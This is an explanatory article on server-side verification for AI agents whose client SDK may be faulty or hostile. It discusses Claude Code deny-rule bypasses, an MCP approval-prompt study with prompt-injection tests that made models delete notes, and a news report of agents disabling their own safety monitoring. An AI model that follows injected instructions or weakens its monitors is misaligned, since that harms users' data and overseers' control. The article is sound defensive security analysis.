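# What a server can verify when an AI agent's client SDK may be faulty or dishonest

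## How an agent's tool call is executed, and three kinds of client

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to reach anything outside the conversation, such as a customer database or a bank account, it produces a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A software library called the *client SDK* (software development kit) picks up the request and either runs the function or forwards the request to a service that can. The SDK runs on a machine that belongs to whoever deploys the agent, such as a server in a company's data centre or an employee's laptop.

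The services that hold the data and the money do not control that machine and only receive requests from it over a network. Yet developers put much of the protection around agents inside the client SDK: the rules about which tools the model may use, the prompts that ask a person to approve an action, and the log of what happened. These protections work only while the SDK runs correctly and its reports are true. Otherwise, a server's operator can rely only on what the server can check itself.

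### One refund, step by step

Suppose a shop hires a contractor to answer customer emails, and the contractor uses an AI agent to do it. A customer writes that order 881 arrived broken and asks for a refund of 150 euros. The shop requires a supervisor to approve any refund above 100 euros. The steps below follow *How tool use works*, from Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models. Other providers' interfaces differ more in field names than in structure.

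1. The contractor's application sends the customer's email to the model provider, along with a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name and a schema, which describes the arguments the tool takes. One of the tools is `issue_refund`.
2. The model provider returns a response with the stop reason `tool_use`. Inside is a block with the tool's name and its arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data: order 881, amount 150, currency EUR.
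3. The client SDK on the contractor's machine reads the block, applies its local rules, shows the supervisor an approval prompt, and calls the payment service with a credential that the contractor holds.
4. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation.
5. The client SDK puts the confirmation into a `tool_result` block and sends it to the model provider in a new request, together with the earlier messages. The loop goes round until a response arrives with some other stop reason, by which point the model has usually written its reply to the customer.

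Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Developers can write this loop themselves or leave it to a library. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* points them to Tool Runner, a library that manages the calls automatically.

Four machines take part if the shop has put a policy gateway (a server that checks requests against the shop's rules) in front of the payment service.

| Machine | Who controls it | What its operator can observe directly |
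|---|---|---|
| Model servers | Model provider | The conversation as the client sent it, and the tool call the model produced |
| Support application with the client SDK | Contractor | Everything on that machine, including the approval prompt |
| Policy gateway | Shop | The request as the client forwarded it |
| Payment service | Payment company | The request it received, its own records, and whether the money moved |

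"Server" can therefore mean a model provider, a policy gateway or the service that holds the money, and each can verify different things. The payment company knows directly whether the refund happened. The model provider receives the schema and the returned result but never the function's code, so it sees "refund confirmed" only as text sent from the contractor's machine. The exception is a small group of tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and code execution, where the provider knows first-hand what ran. But according to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to functions that developers define and run themselves.

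Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard with its own names for these roles. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a *host*, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls; *clients*, connectors inside the host that each talk to exactly one server; and *servers*, which offer the tools. An MCP client is therefore narrower than a client SDK. The host handles the user's authorisation decisions and enforces security policy and consent. If a tool server needs to ask the user something, which MCP calls *elicitation*, the host relays the question. The client declares its capabilities on every request.

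The protocol's designers deliberately keep the full conversation away from tool servers, which receive only the context they need. This is good for privacy, but it means a refund server cannot check whether the customer's email asked for a refund. An MCP server can also be a local process that runs on the same machine as the host, under the control of the same person. A check in such a server gives the payment company no more assurance than a check in the client SDK.

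### Honest, buggy and hostile clients

An *honest* client follows the protocol. It shows the prompt, forwards the arguments unchanged and reports the result. If the model misreads the email and writes order 818, which is somebody else's purchase, and the supervisor clicks yes without looking closely, an honest client will still submit the wrong refund request.

A *buggy* client is one whose developers meant it to follow the protocol, but whose code does not. For example, the model might write the amount as text where the SDK expects a number. The comparison with the 100-euro limit then crashes, the error handler skips the prompt, and the refund goes out without approval. Such a check *fails open*, meaning the action proceeds when the check cannot finish. If it *failed closed*, the SDK would refuse the refund.

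A *hostile* client sends whatever serves the person who controls it. For example, an employee of the contractor might delete the approval prompt from the SDK, have it request the refund on order 881 for a friend who is keeping the undamaged goods, and write a supervisor's name in the log. The employee doesn't have to break into anything, because they are only editing software on a work computer.

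Suppose the payment service's request format has an `approved` field that the client fills in. All three clients can send an identical request for order 881, with an amount of 150 euros and `approved` set to "true". The honest client sends it because a supervisor clicked to approve it, the buggy one because the field defaults to "true", and the hostile one because the employee typed the value. The credential doesn't distinguish them either, because it is stored on the contractor's machine and works with every version of the SDK. The server therefore can't tell from a single well-formed request how that request was produced.

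The payment company can check its own records to see whether order 881 exists, whether it cost 150 euros and whether the customer has already been refunded. These checks stop a refund of 1,500 euros whatever kind of client requests it, but they don't detect that no supervisor approved the request. The company can learn more from a series of requests than from one, since forty approvals within a minute would be odd for a human supervisor.

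Any value that a client reports about itself is useful for finding faulty clients but close to worthless against hostile ones. A bug stays the same until someone fixes it, so even a weak test can catch it. The server might, for instance, require the SDK's version number and reject releases with known faults. The employee in the example can get past this test by editing the version number.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. The customer's email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund nine other orders as well. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes several widely used lists of software security risks, ranks this kind of goal hijacking first among the risks to AI agents. Its example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused AI assistants to leak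 data silently. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection also remains first on OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications.

If the model has been injected but the client is honest, the client SDK is part of the defence. Its rules still apply, the supervisor still gets nine unexpected prompts, and the log is accurate. A hostile client provides none of these protections, however well the model behaves. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Proof that a request reached the payment service unaltered would defeat some hostile clients, but an injected request would pass that test because the model did produce it. An injected model can also lead to a hostile client if it has a tool for shell commands, since an injected instruction could then change the SDK's settings partway through a session.

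### Older ideas about where a check belongs

Computer security researchers addressed most of these problems decades before language models. A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by James P. Anderson, popularised the *reference monitor*, a set of requirements for any mechanism that controls access. The mechanism must run on every access, be safe from tampering by anyone subject to it, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

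If the 100-euro rule is inside the contractor's SDK, it does not run on every access, because the contractor can call the payment service from any other program with the same credential. It is not tamper-proof, because the contractor owns the machine. It may well be small enough to analyse, but analysing the published library reveals little about the copy that is running. The same rule inside the payment service can meet all three requirements, provided the service cannot issue a refund without applying it.

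That condition is called *complete mediation*, which means that every route to an action passes through the check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of design principles they published in 1975, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* applies that list to the gateways and tool brokers of today's agents.

Deciding whether to allow an action is also separate from enforcing that decision. CSF Tools' *AC-24*, which reproduces a control from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the decision, which applies authorisation information to a specific access, from the enforcement that follows. The *enforcement point* is the component that can stop the action. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a policy engine in public preview, the engine decides and the host enforces. The host submits a description of what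 the agent is about to do, and the engine, which fails closed, returns a verdict. A modified host can ignore a correct refusal and let the payment go through.

Companies have often tried to make the client itself dependable, with poor results. A *trusted client* is a device or program that sits in the user's hands but contains restrictions in the provider's interest, such as an online game that tries to prevent cheating or the scrambling system on DVDs. In 1999 programmers published a working DVD descrambler that anyone with a computer could use. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote a year later that any protection works against average users but none works against skilled attackers. An agent's SDK has the same weakness, because once one person finds the edit, everybody else can copy it.

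MITRE, an American research organisation that maintains a public list of software weaknesses, lists this mistake as *CWE-602*, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security". It defines the weakness as a server relying on the client to implement a mechanism meant to protect the server. In MITRE's example, a server has one command that logs a user in and another that changes the user's address. The client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, and the server assumes it has done so. An attacker can remove the login line from the client and change anyone's address. The `approved` field in the refund request has the same flaw.

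This weakness is common. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 285 records under this heading in mid-July 2026, possibly with some duplicates. One GCVE record concerns a website plugin for prize draws. The visitor's browser reported to the server which prize had been won, so attackers could change one number and win the best prize every time.

MITRE advises repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. Client-side checks still have minor uses. They give users quick feedback, and if input arrives that a working client would have rejected, the server's operator has a hint that someone is attacking. This advice only partly solves the refund problem, because the payment service can easily repeat the comparison with 100 euros but cannot repeat the supervisor's click. To verify the click, it needs evidence that the client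 can pass on but cannot forge.

### What OWASP's AI standard asks for

OWASP also publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of testable requirements. The stable release, version 1.0, has 191 requirements by OWASP's count, sorted into three levels of assurance. OWASP recommends level 2 as the minimum for most production systems. In April 2026, shortly before the final release, the text of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, required application logic or a policy engine to enforce every access control decision, "never" the AI model itself, and allowed nothing the model writes to override the result. OWASP placed this requirement at level 2. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists runtime authorisation and human approval for high-impact actions among the subjects of the released chapter, so the chapter still covers the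 topic, though the wording or numbering may have changed.

Under this requirement, the model writing "the supervisor has agreed" does not count as approval. But the requirement only distinguishes the model from ordinary code. It does not specify whose machine that code runs on, and a rule in the contractor's SDK is also application logic. A strict reader could therefore consider the requirement met while the CWE-602 problem remains entirely unsolved.

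Other OWASP guidance addresses this gap. Its general standard for web applications (version 4.0.3, as reproduced in OWASP's *Access Control Architecture*) calls for access control at trusted enforcement points, never on the client, and for all requests to pass through a single well-vetted mechanism. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* tells developers to implement authorisation in the downstream systems and to validate every request there. Google gives similar advice to makers of phone apps, which run on users' own devices. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* says that any backend a model's function calls can reach should do its own authentication, authorisation and input validation.

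### Evidence that a client can carry

Five standard tools let a server accept evidence by way of a client without trusting the client.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint of a message, computed by a hash function. SHA-256, for example, turns a message of any length into 256 bits. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same digest, and changing a refund from 150 euros to 151 produces a completely different one. But the function works on bytes, and two programs may write the same refund differently, for example by putting the order number and amount in a different order. Both sides therefore need a *canonical form*, a fixed way of writing a request as bytes, so that equal requests always give equal digests. A digest alone doesn't show who sent a message, because anyone can compute one.

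A *message authentication code* (MAC) adds a secret key. The sender feeds the key and the message into a function and attaches the output to the message. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the shop's gateway and the payment service share a key that the contractor lacks, the gateway can give the contractor an approval for 150 euros on order 881, and the contractor can deliver it but can't alter it without detection. But anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one, so in a dispute the shop and the payment company could each say that the other had made the approval.

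A *digital signature* uses different keys for signing and checking. The supervisor's phone signs the refund with a private key, and the payment service checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. A valid signature shows that someone used that private key on exactly that message. If the client SDK holds the private key, a hostile client can sign anything, so a valid signature is no evidence that the supervisor agreed.

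A *nonce* is a value meant for use only once, usually a long random number. Without one, a genuine approval works a second time, which is called a *replay*, and the customer receives 300 euros. The payment service prevents replays by keeping a list of the nonces it has accepted and refusing any repeat. The list has to be on the server's side. The signature or MAC has to cover the nonce, because otherwise the client could attach a new nonce to an old approval.

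An *expiry* time limits how long an approval stays valid. The signature also covers this time, and the server checks it against its own clock. The contractor therefore can't use an approval saved from last month, even if it was never used before. Expiry also keeps the list of nonces manageable, since the server can delete a nonce once its approval has expired.

OWASP combined all of these in the April text of *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*. It required approvals of high-impact actions to have a signature or MAC over the exact parameters, the requester's identity and the execution context, plus a single-use nonce and a maximum lifetime. Tying an approval to the exact content of one request is called *request binding*, and some newer designs build on it with permits, which are short-lived authorisations for one specified action. OWASP also required the approval request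 to display the complete, untruncated parameters. This is harder to verify remotely, because the screen may belong to the client.

### Five questions for every case

1. Who sent this? A credential identifies an account or a key, and an ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. Nor is the name of an agent enough. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that an agent's own identifier can never be the responsible party, and that responsibility has to trace back to the person or organisation that gave it the task.

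2. Is it exactly what someone approved? The supervisor agreed to 150 euros on order 881. The payment service needs a way to notice if the amount, the order or the recipient has changed since.

3. Has someone used it before? Only a component that remembers earlier requests can answer, and a client that stands to gain from a second refund is the wrong place for that memory.

4. Did a person agree? This is the hardest to settle from a server. A signature can show that a key took part. Whether a supervisor read the prompt, or was even in the room, is a fact about the contractor's office.

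5. Did the reported result happen? The payment company can consult its own ledger, while the model provider has only the text of the tool result. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends an audit trail of agents' actions and outcomes in tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify. Such storage protects an entry from the moment someone writes it. If the contractor's SDK writes "refund declined" after the money has gone, the storage will preserve that entry faithfully.

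## Claude Code's deny rules: faults in a client that means to comply

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs on a programmer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs the shell commands that the model proposes, so it does the job of a client SDK. Programmers can give it rules about what the model may do. Two bugs made public in February and April 2026 stopped it from applying those rules properly, even when the user wasn't hostile.

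### How Claude Code applies a rule

Suppose a programmer at the contractor from the refund example uses Claude Code to maintain the support application. The credential for the payment service is in a file on the same computer, and the programmer doesn't want the model to see it, so they write a *deny rule* that names the Read tool and the file's path. Claude Code also has *ask rules*, which make it stop for approval, and *allow rules*, which let it go ahead without asking.

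A project can also keep rules in its code repository, so that every developer gets the same set, and administrators can deploy rules in managed settings that individual users can't override. A user also creates a rule by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" at a prompt for a shell command.

When the model proposes an action, Anthropic describes roughly this sequence:

1. Claude Code runs any *hooks*, which are small programs that someone has registered to inspect tool calls before they run. A hook can block the call, force a prompt or approve the call.
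2. It compares the call with the deny rules. A match means refusal, even if a hook approved the call or a narrower allow rule also matches.
3. It compares the call with the ask rules, and a match brings up a prompt.
4. It compares the call with the allow rules, and a match lets the call run.
5. If no rule matches, the session's permission mode decides. In Manual mode a built-in set of read-only commands runs at once, and most other commands bring up a prompt.

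Other agents check rules in a different order. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow before ask, so a call that matches both runs immediately, while Claude Code would ask the user first.

Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the deny rules. Instructions in a prompt or project file can change what the model attempts, but not what Claude Code permits.

### A denied file behind a symbolic link

A *symbolic link* is a file-system entry that points to another file, so opening the link opens that file. If the programmer's project folder contains a link to the credential file under another name, the model can issue a read request for the link. The deny rule should still apply, because the read returns the same credential. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.7, the rule could fail to apply, according to GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), a record published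 on 6 February as CVE-2026-25724.

The advisory published through GitHub rates the fault's severity 2.3 out of 10, or Low, while NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, rates it 7.5, or High. The scores use different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions. The lower score is based on a small loss of confidentiality and some passive involvement by the user, and the higher one on a serious loss and no user involvement. For a file that holds a payment credential, the higher estimate of the loss seems more accurate. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the fault on the day of publication.

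Anthropic had fixed almost the same error four months earlier. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes deny rules that failed to account for symbolic links in versions before 1.0.120. Claude Code now checks both the path in the request and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do. When a tool opens the file, the tool confirms that the path still leads to the same place, in case the link has changed since the check. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule written with the path of a linked folder still missed requests that gave the folder's real location.

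### A refusal that became a prompt

A single line of shell code can contain many commands. Claude Code splits such a line into *subcommands* and is meant to refuse the whole line if a deny rule matches any of them. On 2 April 2026, the security firm Adversa AI reported in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* that this check had a limit of 50 subcommands. Above the limit, Claude Code skipped the deny rules for the entire line and showed an ordinary approval prompt. The firm found the limit after Claude Code's source code leaked, according to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*.

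Anthropic's engineers had added the limit because analysing each part of a very long command froze the interface. According to a comment in the code, legitimate commands don't split into so many parts, and asking the user is a safe default when the software can't prove a command safe. This reasoning is reasonable for commands that people type, but a model will write a command of any length if a project file tells it to, and an attacker may have written that file.

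Adversa AI rated the fault High and called the bypass silent. "Silent" is not quite accurate, because the prompt in the firm's own test included a notice that the command had too many parts to check individually. An attentive user had some warning, but couldn't tell from the prompt that a deny rule covered the command. The firm also argues that automated pipelines would approve the prompt without a person seeing it. That depends on the configuration, because Claude Code has one mode that skips prompts and another that refuses any call that would need one. The danger was probably greatest for people who had turned prompts off and relied on deny rules alone.

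It is also unclear which release fixed the fault. Adversa AI referred only to "public builds", without a range of versions, and added on 4 April that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly" fixed it. That version came out on 1 April, the day before the report. Its release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, mention a fix for "deny-rule degradation", but in a line about PowerShell, whereas the report concerned the Bash shell. The connection between that release and the reported fault is therefore Adversa AI's inference. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists two more faults of this type, one fixed on 9 April, in which certain piped commands turned a deny into a prompt, and one fixed on 10 April, in which a hook could do the same.

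### Why these checks go wrong

Claude Code matches a deny rule against the text of a path or command, but the operating system decides what that text does. The file system determines which file a path leads to, and a shell command can start the same program in many ways. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a Bash deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", but it keeps extending what the rules catch. On 17 April it made them apply to commands inside wrappers such as `sudo`, which runs another command with higher privileges. *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a July change that made the check fail closed for some redirections that Bash and Claude Code's analyser had interpreted differently. To catch every case, the analyser would have to read every command exactly as the shell does, including the parts that depend on files and settings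 that may change before the command runs.

Checks also take time, so developers limit them. Adversa AI blames the limit of 50 subcommands on the price of model tokens, but the engineers' ticket it cites is about a frozen interface. Its preferred fix even relies on deny rules being quick to match, because Claude Code would compare every subcommand with them first and apply the limit only to the slower analysis that follows. A simpler fix would be to refuse any command above the limit, but this would block some legitimate builds.

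When a check can't finish, the fallback is safe only if it is at least as strict as any rule that Claude Code might have skipped. A prompt is stricter than running the command but weaker than refusing it. Since July, Claude Code has always prompted for commands longer than 10,000 characters. This is an improvement for commands that might otherwise have run automatically, but falling back to a prompt would weaken a deny rule.

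Hooks and settings files have the same problem. Ishikawa lists a bug, fixed in July, in which a hook signalled that a call should stop but Claude Code let it continue because other output from the hook was badly formatted. On 3 November Anthropic added an option, off by default, to the Agent SDK, its library for building agents, that makes a failed hook callback block the action "instead of letting it run". If a settings file has a syntax error, its rules may not apply, and in April Anthropic added a warning about this to its VS Code extension. Since version 2.1.92, administrators can make Claude Code exit at startup if it fails to fetch a fresh copy of the managed settings.

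### What a server would have seen

In the symbolic link case, the read happened entirely on the programmer's computer. The model provider's servers had the path, because the model wrote it, and then received the file's contents in an ordinary tool result. They could not determine where the link led. They might have detected that the text looked like a credential, but the deny rule was in a settings file on the programmer's computer. The payment service would have received nothing until someone used the credential, which would have been valid.

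The provider had more information about the long command, because the model had written out every subcommand. A server with a copy of the deny rules could have done the matching that Claude Code skipped, but it couldn't have detected whether a prompt appeared or who answered it. Any outside service that the command contacted would have received a normal request.

Anthropic already does some checking on its servers. In *auto mode*, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and this review can run on a server. The server's verdict doesn't depend on Claude Code's local parser, but Claude Code still has to send the call to the server and follow the verdict. A client can stop enforcing rules even when the user isn't hostile. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes one such case, in which agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's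 internal safety monitoring during their tasks.

### Old versions and reported version numbers

A fix protects users only once it is installed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) notes that automatic updates delivered the symbolic link fix, but users who update manually had to install it themselves. Users can turn automatic updates off. Anthropic issued 17 releases between 1 and 18 April, so a company that tests each release before installing it will often be running an old one.

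Since June, administrators have been able to set a minimum and maximum Claude Code version for their organisation, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) reports. Claude Code itself enforces this range, but only from version 2.1.163, so the releases with the February fault don't contain the code that would block them.

A server could instead reject old version numbers, which would catch most people who had forgotten to update, but not a hostile client. A later section covers other ways Anthropic has tried to recognise its genuine client.

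Even a true version number doesn't establish that the rules work. A server that required version 1.0.120 or later after October 2025, because of the first symbolic link fault, would still have accepted every release up to 2.1.7, all of which had the second fault. There is no firmly established version to require for the limit of 50 subcommands. An up-to-date copy of Claude Code reports the same version number whether its rules are in force or its settings file is unreadable.

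### The case for client-side rules

Despite these faults, client-side rules are worth having. They are fast, because Claude Code can check a call without waiting for a network reply. They can also use information that a remote server lacks, such as which folder the session is in, where a link leads and whether the user has chosen to trust a repository. The symbolic link fault had to be fixed on the programmer's computer, because only software there could follow the link.

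Deny rules are the only check on many actions. Deleting a local file, for example, doesn't require a remote service that could refuse the request. A deny rule that works most of the time will still prevent many accidents and some injected commands.

A *sandbox* adds a second local barrier. According to a University of Vermont guide for its own users, Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own process, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox, whatever the command does. With a network sandbox, an overlong command could still have been approved but couldn't have connected to a blocked host. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in Read tool, so it wouldn't have stopped that tool from following the link to the credential.

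The payment company can't verify from outside that either barrier is switched on. The contractor could keep this credential on a separate machine that Claude Code can't access, so that protecting it doesn't depend on either barrier.

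## Approval prompts in 41 MCP hosts: a check the server cannot see

In the Claude Code faults, no outside server could tell whether an approval prompt had appeared. MCP tool servers have the same problem with every host, but the protocol also lets them question the user directly. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the host or the server asks the user for confirmation before a tool does something destructive. Under default settings, neither does for most pairs of a destructive tool and a popular open-source host application.

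### Two places to ask the user

Suppose the shop offers `issue_refund` through an MCP server. The contractor's host can show a prompt before it forwards the call. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but this is a "SHOULD", which is weaker than a requirement, and the specification doesn't prescribe any kind of prompt. The host doesn't report whether it showed one, so the shop's server receives the same tool call whether the supervisor clicked yes or nobody was asked.

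The server can also request the user's approval through elicitation. Instead of making the refund, it replies that it needs more input and includes a question ("Refund 150 euros on order 881?") and a description of the form to display. The host shows the form, then sends the tool call again with the user's answer, which is `accept`, `decline` or, if the user closed the dialog without choosing, `cancel`. A later section covers how the server resumes the interrupted call.

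Elicitation works only with hosts that declare support for it. Until the July 2026 revision, a client declared its capabilities once, in an opening handshake that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists as removed. The declaration now comes with each request, and if it is missing, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids the server to send the question. The designers leave open whether the server should then carry out the call, so some servers carry it out and others refuse.

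### What a destructive-tool annotation does

Annotations travel the other way, from the server to the host. They are optional labels on a tool, and four of them are true-or-false hints about its behaviour:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may delete or overwrite things, and don't only add to them.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the same call is safe.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside systems.

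By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes. With good annotations, a host could run `list_orders` immediately but ask for approval before running `issue_refund`.

A server can annotate a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. On its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox. Even a truthful annotation protects the user only if it causes the host to ask for approval.

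Many servers don't supply annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 servers that run on the user's own machine, chosen at random from MCP's official registry. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that started, 58.8% had no annotations. Each server annotated either all of its tools or none. Annotations seem to be more common on remote servers. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the annotation fields were widely used, but only as coarse hints. For example, no field specifies how the host can undo a refund.

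### How the study measured the servers

Yao and colleagues started from the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry. They narrowed these to 17,554 public projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, then took the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. They read the code without running it.

A tool counted as destructive if a call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The destructive tools were then sorted into five tiers by what the server does before acting.

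| Tier | Server's confirmation under default settings |
|---|---|
| T0 | None, and no destructive annotation |
| T1 | A destructive annotation only |
| T2 | A confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as `confirm=true` |
| T3 | Asks the user by elicitation, but runs anyway if the host cannot relay the question (fails open) |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered, by elicitation or through another channel such as a web page (fails closed) |

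T2 doesn't involve a person, though it looks like a safeguard in the code. The refund server replies that the call needs `confirm=true`, and the model repeats the call with that argument.

A program extracted 16,711 tools from the sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, mostly based on their names, annotations and descriptions. The researchers set aside 100 used to develop the program, then drew 366 of the remaining flagged tools for closer reading. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately. Their labels matched on tier for 95% of the tools and on destructiveness for 89%, and a third model resolved the differences. The final labels classed 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

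The models' labels were mostly right when the researchers checked them. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and the tier they agreed on matched the models' tier for 58. The two people were sure whether the action was destructive for 56 tools, and the models disagreed with them on five of those. In all five, the models had labelled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The researchers also edited the confirmation code of 20 tools to give each a known tier, left four others unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified all of these correctly.

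The flagging program was much less reliable. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, it had flagged 54 of the 319 destructive tools. The researchers added the missing tools to their estimate and weighted each labelled tool by how many tools it represented. Among tools that the program had provisionally put in T0, each one from a popular repository represented about 7 tools, and each one from the random group represented about 123.

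### Most servers leave the question to the host

By this estimate, 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 95%. About 70% of destructive tools are in T0 and 20% are in T1. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain than the total, since the interval for T0 alone runs from 43% to 88%. Another 8.9% are in T2, and less than 1% are in T3 and T4 combined, the two tiers in which the server itself tries to reach a person.

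Elicitation is so rare that the researchers studied it separately, by reading all 36 repositories in the sample that mention it. In 19 of them, they found a total of 168 tools that ask the user for input by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 38 of the tools stop, 30 run anyway, and 100 fall back on a flag that the model can set. So 130 of the 168 can run without an answer from a person.

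One server in the registry has a tool that deletes an entire database. The tool asks the user for confirmation through elicitation, but if the host doesn't support elicitation, it deletes the database anyway. Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel neither relay such questions nor prompt before MCP calls by default, so with any of these hosts, a call to the tool deletes the database without the user's confirmation.

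Some servers fail open by design. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, left its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That default would be reasonable if most clients gated those calls.

### Most hosts do not ask either

The study covered 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are SDKs for building agents. An AI coding agent traced the path of an ordinary MCP tool call through each host's source code, from the model's request to the server, under default settings. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result as the first for all 20.

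Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt for approval before ordinary calls. Codex CLI decides whether to prompt based on the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code uses a language model as a classifier. The remaining 32 hosts, 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs, have no approval step by default.

The result for applications is more worrying than the result for SDKs. An SDK's developers can reasonably leave approval to whoever builds the application, and 12 of the 16 SDKs provide an approval option or a hook for it. But someone who installs a finished application may never look for an approval setting.

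In 39 of the 41 hosts, annotating a tool as destructive changed nothing on the path that the agents traced. Some of these hosts prompted whether or not the tool had the annotation, and the others did not prompt in either case. In March, the Model Context Protocol blog had described triggering confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found a blocking approval step in 37.2%. The share is similar among Yao and colleagues' 25 applications, where eight (32%) have a rule-based approval step by default. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code and didn't trace whether it runs in a fresh installation. They also found that 20.0%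 of applications have neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools.

Approval was off by default in many hosts, and the same is true of other protections. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 coding agents for ten kinds of security mechanism. About half of the mechanisms it could confirm are off until the user switches them on.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen by default. Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs had no enforced approval. The host prompted the user in 31.9%, and the server reached the user in only 2.9%. Across all 41 hosts, 74.9% of pairs had no enforced approval.

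These are shares of pairs. The share of actual calls could be quite different, because VS Code counts the same as a chat application with a few hundred users, and some users turn prompts on or off. The results also depend on which hosts are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share for applications fell to 47.5%. A drop of that size implies that almost no destructive call runs unapproved by default in those seven, but the researchers relied on documentation for them because they couldn't read the code.

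### An injected deletion

To test whether hosts behaved as their source code suggested, the researchers built a small server with a `delete_note` tool and connected seven hosts to it. Five, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, deleted a note at the user's request without showing an approval prompt. Crush and Codex CLI showed a dialog first, and cancelling it prevented the call. When the researchers ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused the call because nobody could approve it.

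They then tested prompt injection on four of the SDKs. The user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The list came back with an added instruction to delete "tax records 2025". The researchers worded this instruction in four ways, including as a note from the account's owner and as an error message. They used one server that had only an annotation and another that required `confirm=true`. On the second server, they also varied whether the injected text mentioned the flag.

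| Model | Injected deletions in 240 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

Four of the five models together carried out the deletion in 479 of their 960 runs (50%). Including DeepSeek's model lowers the rate to 40%. All five are low-cost models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these rates can't predict how often a leading model would follow the same instruction.

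On the server with only an annotation, nothing blocks a deletion once the model decides to make it, whichever model is running, and all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. The flag was a weak obstacle. When the injected text didn't mention it, the models still set it and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts, having learned of it from the tool's description or the server's refusal.

Zhu and colleagues attacked coding agents and found that switching on automatic approval raised the attacks' success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%. The setting also helped the agents finish their legitimate tasks, which is a good reason for users to switch it on.

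### What better defaults would cost

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen to the same pairs if every host or every server changed its default.

| Change | Unapproved pairs, 25 applications | Unapproved pairs, all 41 hosts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 74.9% | |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 69.1% | Slightly more prompts |
| Every host prompts unless a tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 5.4% | Many prompts for harmless tools |
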